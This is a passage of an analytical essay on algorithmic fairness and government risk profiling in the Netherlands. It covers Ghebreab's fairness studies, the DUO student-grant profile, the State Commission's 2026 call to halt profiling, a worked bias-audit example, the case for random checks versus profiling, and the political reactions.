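The University of Amsterdam's *Civic AI Lab shared valuable lessons* (2024) credits the lab with a "significant scientific and societal impact". Ghebreab's recent health studies are more modest and examine whether researchers look for unfairness at all.

Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, began with the publications of Amsterdam's municipal health service. They found no machine learning there and widened the search to the whole country. This gave them 35 papers from 2021 to early 2025, on subjects such as infectious disease and mental health. Two reviewers scored each paper on ten questions, from 0 if it didn't address the matter to 3 if it did so extensively. These are some of the average scores:

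| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sampling and missing data | 1.64 |
| Bias in the data | 0.74 |
| Groups at risk | 0.37 |
| Reducing fairness-related harm | 0.13 |
| Sensitive attributes, such as ethnicity | 0.07 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 0.06 |

Thirty-one of the 35 papers didn't mention fairness. None used differential fairness or any other fairness metric.

The scores measure what researchers reported. A model can be fair even if nobody checked, so the review's "high risk" label, given to eight of its ten questions, is easy to misread. The reviewers also adjusted the label's cut-offs to fit the scores they had found. Their sample came from the top results of two Google Scholar searches, and only two of the models were in practical use. Still, a health service wanting to adopt one of the others would learn very little from the paper about whom it might fail.

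A later survey, *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026), suggests one reason. The researchers interviewed four experts and then surveyed 73 people working on machine learning and public health in the Netherlands. Of the respondents, 79 per cent reported only little to moderate familiarity with algorithmic fairness. About 70 per cent had had little or no opportunity to learn about it, and nobody kept up with the subject through training at their own organisation. As the researchers acknowledge, the sample is too small and self-selected to give percentages for the whole field. Neither study detects discrimination against any particular group of patients.

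In its school project, the lab tested a remedy for problems with how Amsterdam assigns secondary school places. Children can apply to any school in the city, and an algorithm called deferred acceptance assigns the places. It tries each child's choices in order and uses lottery numbers to decide who gets into a school with too many applicants. Most children get one of their top choices, but a few get a school as low as eighteenth on their list. In 2024 Ghebreab and three colleagues published a paper comparing this algorithm with rank minimisation, which aims to place children, on average, as high on their lists as possible.

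Suppose Anna and Tom both want school A most, and only A and B have a place left. B is Anna's second choice and Tom's tenth. If Anna wins the lottery, she gets A and Tom gets his tenth choice. Rank minimisation gives A to Tom and B to Anna, so the worst anyone gets is a second choice. But Anna's parents can get her into A by falsely listing B twelfth, which sends Tom to B. Deferred acceptance doesn't reward this kind of lying, which is why many economists and officials prefer it.

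The researchers worked out the best way for a family to cheat and simulated what would happen. Rank minimisation did about as well as or better than the current method in 14 of 16 scenarios.

That is a good reason to consider the change, but a better average may not mean less inequality. When the team later worked with parents, those with higher incomes were more confident about the school system, while parents from marginalised communities were more often anxious and confused. If confident parents are also better at cheating, the new method could help the average child and still widen the gap between rich and poor. To find out, researchers would need to break down the results by income.

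The transport research that Ghebreab described in his lecture is also done in simulation. It tests how fairly new public transport networks would give people access to the city and its schools.

### Inverse surveillance

In the same lecture, Ghebreab spoke briefly of "inverse surveillance AI", which would be used to monitor governments and companies and hold them to account. He gave no example, but a Dutch pilot comes fairly close. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2021) describes how the pilot's algorithm learned from texts that discriminated by age and then searched about two million job advertisements. It found more than 40,000 passages that could count as discriminatory. At a minute per advertisement, one inspector would have needed more than fifteen years of full-time work to read all two million.

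The Labour Inspectorate could use such a list to find employers, and employers could use it to correct their advertisements. Somebody would still have to check the passages, because a phrase that resembles discrimination may have a lawful explanation. The search also misses any employer who writes a neutral advertisement and then rejects applicants because they are older.

Belgium goes further. Labour inspectors there who receive a complaint may search and combine databases for signs of discrimination. If they find enough, a prosecutor can authorise "mystery calls", in which inspectors pose as applicants or customers. According to Gerards and Xenidis, the instructions for using this power are confidential and little is known about how it works.

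In both cases the state would be monitoring employers. Ghebreab's idea also includes monitoring the state, which is harder because, while anyone can collect job advertisements, people often don't know that an authority has profiled them, let alone which criteria it used.

### The missing column

Another advantage of job advertisements is that they can be searched for discriminatory wording without data about the applicants. Discriminatory decisions are much harder to find without such data. If the employer in the earlier example had never recorded origin, the only possible comparison would be between men and women, and the employer would look fair because both figures are 40 per cent.

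Yet European privacy law forbids organisations from processing data that reveal someone's race or ethnic origin, unless a legal exception applies. There is good reason for this, because the same data that help an auditor find discrimination could also help an official discriminate.

The State Commission nevertheless wants the government to collect equality data, meaning data broken down by protected traits to reveal and reduce inequality. It argues that without such data, authorities can hardly fight discrimination or tell whether their policies work. It also considers collecting this data part of the state's existing duty to promote equality.

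The commission attaches conditions, some of them from European guidelines, which recommend self-identification, where people state their own ethnicity, sexual orientation or other traits. An official who guesses from a surname or a parent's birthplace will misclassify some people. Official categories can also be crude. Altamirano and colleagues note in their review that Statistics Netherlands sorted people by background into "Western" and "non-Western" until 2022. Taking part should be voluntary, and participants should have a real say in how their data is collected, used and shared.

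Asking people for consent to record their origin protects them, but it can distort the count. In the example, the employer invited 30 of the 100 minority men. Suppose all 30 agree to state their origin afterwards, but only 30 of the 70 rejected men do. The data would then include 30 invitations among 60 men, or 50 per cent, and the gap with majority men would disappear. A careful researcher could notice the problem, because the employer knows how many people it invited overall and can compare that with the people who answered.

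Consent also means less when someone depends on the organisation that asks for it. A parent on benefits may not feel free to refuse the benefits office. It would probably help if an independent body held the answers and never passed them to the officials who make the decisions.

### Profiling meant to help

Unlike equality data, which describe groups, profiling can single out individuals. When the government set up the State Commission in 2022, it asked the commission whether risk profiles could use race and nationality solely to protect or support people. The commission answered in 2026 that direct distinctions by race or nationality would be lawful only in very exceptional cases, even with good intentions. It accepted that profiles could help people in theory, but saw little reason at present for the government to use them that way.

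The commission's main reason is that agencies currently struggle to keep track of what their profiles do, don't explain them properly, and involve citizens too little. It also doubts that anyone can always tell in advance whether a profile will be used to support or punish people, since data gathered for one purpose may later serve another. Agencies would again be monitoring the people who depend most on the state, and there are more direct ways to help them.

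Everhardt's plan for birth and youth healthcare data could have led the city to help whole districts or to score individual families. If the data showed that babies in one district often missed their check-ups, the city could open a clinic there without scoring any family. It could also score every family and send a nurse to those with the highest risk. That might reach a child sooner, but it would leave a record that the family was a risk, and another agency might want to see it.

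Ghebreab himself had suggested something similar in 2019, a form of profiling meant to help people. He told Computable that the Dutch asylum agency placed asylum seekers where it had room, and that AI could match newcomers with places where their talents and backgrounds would be most useful. The commission's 2026 report is a joint text and doesn't show whether he has changed his mind.

His suggestion also shows that caution can do harm. A nurse or a welder may spend months in a centre far from any suitable job because it had a free bed. A scheme in which officials asked newcomers for permission, explained why a place was chosen and let them refuse it would meet several of the commission's objections. It would still need an agency that can be trusted not to use the same data against them later.

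## Student grant checks and the 2026 call to halt government profiling

DUO, the Dutch education agency, pays students who live away from home a larger grant than students who live with their parents. Some students claim the larger grant while living with their parents, so DUO sends inspectors to check who lives at an address. The inspectors can't visit everyone, and until 2023 DUO used a risk profile to decide where to send them.

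The profile was a points system written by hand. Students got more points if they were in vocational education rather than at university, if they were younger, and if they lived close to their parents. Staff then chose which high scorers to visit. Each of these criteria can act as a proxy for origin, although none mentions it. A teenager from a migrant family in Rotterdam may find both a vocational college and a room within a few streets of home, while a teenager from a village in Zeeland may have to move across the country to study.

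Ghebreab usually explains bias in terms of training data, but DUO's profile used none. Officials wrote their idea of a suspicious student into the rules. A profile can therefore be biased without machine learning, even when its rules are simple.

In 2023 journalists found that the checks had mainly affected students with a migration background, as Ad Valvas reports in *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The foundation Algorithm Audit then studied the profile in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). DUO didn't record students' origin, so Statistics Netherlands supplied group-level figures. These confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than students of Dutch origin. The study also found that DUO had not looked hard enough at alternatives, according to the State Commission.

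The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, which means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without objective justification. It repaid the fines and offered damages of up to 2,000 euros. DUO is working on a new system, and the education minister, Rianne Letschert, has promised an independent check before it is used.

### The call to halt

On 7 May 2026 the State Commission published *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"). Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, co-chaired the subcommittee behind it. The report covers data-driven profiling, which uses data to sort people by shared traits or behaviour, for instance to decide whom to check for fraud.

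The commission wants the government to stop all current and planned profiling of this kind. It says agencies should instead check a random sample of people, or everybody. An agency that still wants to profile must first show that this is necessary and proportionate, publish its reasons, and test the profile for direct and indirect discrimination. That would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the people it profiles, who can hardly start a case over a profile they don't know about.

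The commission's main complaint is that agencies police themselves and do it badly. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a program that estimates whether someone will reoffend, about 44,000 times a year. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported software errors, outdated data and proxies for migration background, and concluded that the ban on discrimination ruled out its use. The probation service had received warnings in 2020 but stopped using OxRec only after the inspectorate's investigation.

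Agencies also decide for themselves how risky their algorithms are. By 26 March 2026 they had classed 38 of the 1,392 algorithms in the public register as high-risk, and many municipalities had registered none.

All of this shows that profiling has often gone wrong. The commission lists scandals but doesn't estimate how many profiles are in use or what share of them discriminate. It could answer that the agencies made such a count impossible by leaving the register half empty. In an interview on the website of his university, the UvA, Ghebreab called the known cases "likely just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the register is too incomplete to prove it. He also said in the interview that the benefits scandal involved profiling by "(dual) nationality", although the childcare risk model didn't use dual nationality.

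### What a bias audit can show

An agency that has to prove its profile is fair will need a bias audit. In a hypothetical example with 1,500 students, a rule sends an inspector to everyone who lives within five kilometres of their parents. Whatever their origin, 10 per cent of the students who live that close misuse the grant, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Students in group B more often live near their parents.

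| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 500 |
| Live near parents, so get a visit | 100 | 150 |
| Visits that find misuse | 10 | 15 |
| Honest students who get a visit | 90 of 972 | 135 of 478 |

An auditor can use this table to measure fairness in several ways. Inspectors visit 30 per cent of students in group B and 10 per cent of those in group A. One visit in ten finds misuse in both groups, so the rule treats them equally by that metric. Among honest students, however, inspectors visit 28 per cent of group B and only 9 per cent of group A.

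Debiasing means changing the data or the model to reduce such gaps. DUO could close the last gap by visiting only 50 of the 150 students in group B who live near home. But then it would treat two students at the same distance differently because of their origin, and the law forbids direct distinctions by race in a risk profile.

The audit also needs information that the checks don't produce. If inspectors visit only students who live near home, nobody learns that the rate among the others is 2 per cent. The records of the visits would look the same if it were 10 per cent, and then distance would be worthless as a criterion and group B would get the extra visits without justification. To find out the rate, DUO would have to visit some students at random, so even a defender of profiling needs random checks.

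Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology studied such methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which published the results in March 2026. According to the State Commission, they found that fairness metrics partly resemble the legal tests for discrimination, but that numbers alone can't establish discrimination or remedy it. In the example, someone still has to decide whether catching 25 students justifies visiting 225 honest ones, most of them from the smaller group. The Institute therefore recommends that people from different disciplines do the testing, and that agencies keep monitoring a system after launch.

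Debiasing failed in practice in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely closed that gap, but in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

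This supports the commission's view that debiasing alone is not enough. But I don't think it is a simple argument for a halt. Amsterdam tested the model on a limited scale and stopped after looking at the results, which is much of what the commission asks of an agency that wants to resume profiling.

Prior testing is already part of a draft standard for profiling algorithms, which a working group of the Dutch standards institute NEN put out for consultation in March 2026. The draft requires a practical trial and an independent audit before an agency starts using a profile. The commission wants a central regulator to do that testing, because separate agencies can't see their combined effect on people. If five agencies, choosing independently, each check 5 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, each can call the difference small. But someone in the first group then has a 23 per cent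 chance of being checked at least once, compared with 41 per cent for someone in the second.

The regulator would need more money than the present one has. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which now supervises most profiling, was short of staff.

In the UvA interview, Ghebreab says an agency must first demonstrate that its profiling is effective and has no discriminatory effects. He doesn't mention audits, but an agency could hardly meet this condition without one.

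### Do random checks work as well?

Ghebreab makes a stronger claim about the effectiveness of profiling than the joint report does. He told UvA that, according to scientific research, "random sampling is just as effective, if not more effective", but he didn't name a study. The commission writes only that agencies often can't show that profiling works, especially compared with random samples, which leaves open the possibility that profiling has an advantage.

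The difference matters in law. An indirect distinction by race is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are suitable and necessary. If random checks worked just as well, a profile that disadvantages an ethnic group could never be necessary. The NEN working group split over this. The majority thinks a justification is possible in theory. Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete, which campaigns against ethnic profiling, hold that in government risk profiling it never exists in practice, and that the standard should leave no room for it. (Two people from Amnesty and one from Controle Alt Delete also commented on a draft of the commission's report, as did someone from the tax authority.)

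For scientific criticism of profiling's effectiveness, the commission cites *To catch a terrorist* (2010) by the American scientist William Press. His model fits a guard who keeps picking people out of a crowd and doesn't remember whom he has already cleared. Say there is one offender among 100 people. Ten of them look risky and share half the probability, which makes 5 per cent each. The other ninety share the other half, about 0.56 per cent each. This is how many draws the guard needs on average:

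| How the guard picks | Offender is one of the ten | Offender is one of the ninety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally often | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The ten nine times as often | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| The ten three times as often | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Each of the ten is nine times as likely as anyone else to be the offender, so the second guard picks each of them nine times as often. He gains nothing by this, because whenever the offender is someone else, he wastes so many draws on the same ten innocent people. He would do best to weight people by the square root of their risk, which means picking each of the ten three times as often as anyone else.

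In this model, Ghebreab's claim holds against the second guard but not the third, who finds the offender a fifth sooner than random checks would. The model assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, that a check always exposes the offender and that nobody changes their behaviour in response.

The most important assumption is that the guard can't remember who has already been checked. An agency like DUO keeps records and can cross off the students it has visited. Random checks then take 50.5 visits on average, while starting with the ten takes 30.5, so using the profile is clearly faster. These records do go out of date, because a student can move back home after a visit. A wrong profile can also do real harm. If the ten are no riskier than anyone else, the second guard needs 164 draws on average instead of 100, and most of the checks fall on the ten.

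Profiling also does better in the student example. The distance rule found 25 cases in 250 visits, whereas 250 random visits would find about eight of the 50 cases among the 1,500 students. The claim that random checks catch at least as many people as profiling is therefore wrong as a general rule. It holds when the profile has little or no predictive value, or when an agency that keeps no record of whom it has checked relies on the profile too heavily. DUO's profile may have had little or no predictive value, but showing this requires evidence about DUO.

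Ghebreab argues more convincingly in the same interview that catching more fraudsters is too narrow a definition of success. The commission adds that profiling could in theory increase violations, because people outside the profile expect fewer checks. For example, if 1,000 people fit a profile and 9,000 don't, and their violation rates are 10 and 4 per cent, there are 460 violations, and 500 random checks would find 23. Suppose the agency instead uses all 500 checks on the first group, and the violation rate falls to 8 per cent in that group but rises to 5 per cent among the others. The inspectors would look more successful because they would find 40 violations, but the total would have risen to 530.

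These numbers are invented, and the total would fall if the two groups responded differently. But an agency that counts only the cases it catches would never know whether the total had fallen.

The commission also mentions a compromise proposed by Carolus Grütters, which would make random samples the legal default. An agency could depart from it only by showing that random sampling is impossible and that its own selection doesn't discriminate. This would keep the burden of proof on the agency, as the commission wants, without assuming that random checks always catch as many people as profiling does. But "impossible" is a very strict test, and an agency that could catch three times as many offenders with a fair profile would fail it.

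### Reactions

The commission repeated its call in June as one of ten actions in its final report, *Discriminatie doorbreken* (2026). The economist and former health minister Eduard Bomhoff responded in July with *Voortdurend de racismekaart trekken kan heel racistisch zijn* (2026), published on the opinion site Wynia's Week. He argues that using statistics to aim checks need not reflect racist prejudice, and that groups can do worse for reasons other than discrimination. He criticizes the final report and the commission's chair, Joyce Sylvester, but doesn't name Ghebreab.

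Both points are true, but the first doesn't refute the commission's case, because indirect discrimination doesn't require prejudice. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Gesprek over tegengaan discriminatie en racisme* (2026), Sylvester herself told senators in September that civil servants don't go to work intending to discriminate. The second point matters because a gap isn't always proof of discrimination, so an audit has to look at justification as well as rates.

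Bomhoff's examples are weaker. He writes that New York's city council limited airport customs to blind samples shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and reversed this immediately after them. He gives no source, and American customs officers work for the federal government, not the city. He also claims that schools would have to call in either all parents or a random selection when boys misbehave. But a teacher who calls the parents of a boy who disrupted a lesson is responding to something he did, which is not profiling.

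Privacy First, a Dutch privacy foundation, thinks the call doesn't go far enough. In *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026), a letter to parliament also sent on behalf of the human rights lawyers' committee NJCM, it asks for the halt to cover companies that profile people on the state's orders, above all banks, which have to look for money laundering among their customers. It cites ING's public admission in 2025 that customers had experienced discrimination. Extending the halt is sensible, since the state could otherwise stop profiling people itself and leave the same work to their banks. But it would be harder to carry out than a halt to the government's own profiling, because European law requires banks to look for money laundering.

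In parliament on 10 June, Beckerman asked the government to carry out the recommendations in "Principles for profiling" (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The interior minister, Pieter Heerma, has not committed to doing so. On 2 July he wrote that he would answer the profiling report as part of a combined reply to the final report, but could not yet give a date (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026).

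According to the same letter, the ministry is looking into how the whole government could use a tool from the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis that tests algorithms for unequal selection. Heerma promised an update in early 2027. He is also preparing a bill to bring government actions under the equal treatment act, and expects to publish a draft for consultation in the first half of 2027. Currently, someone who suspects discriminatory profiling can take the state to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights only if the case concerns race and social security; anyone else has to go to court.

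When senators met former members of the commission on 29 September, they mainly wanted to know what had happened to the recommendations. On 14 October, the Ministerie van BZK's *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (2026) still dealt with planning the cabinet's reply.
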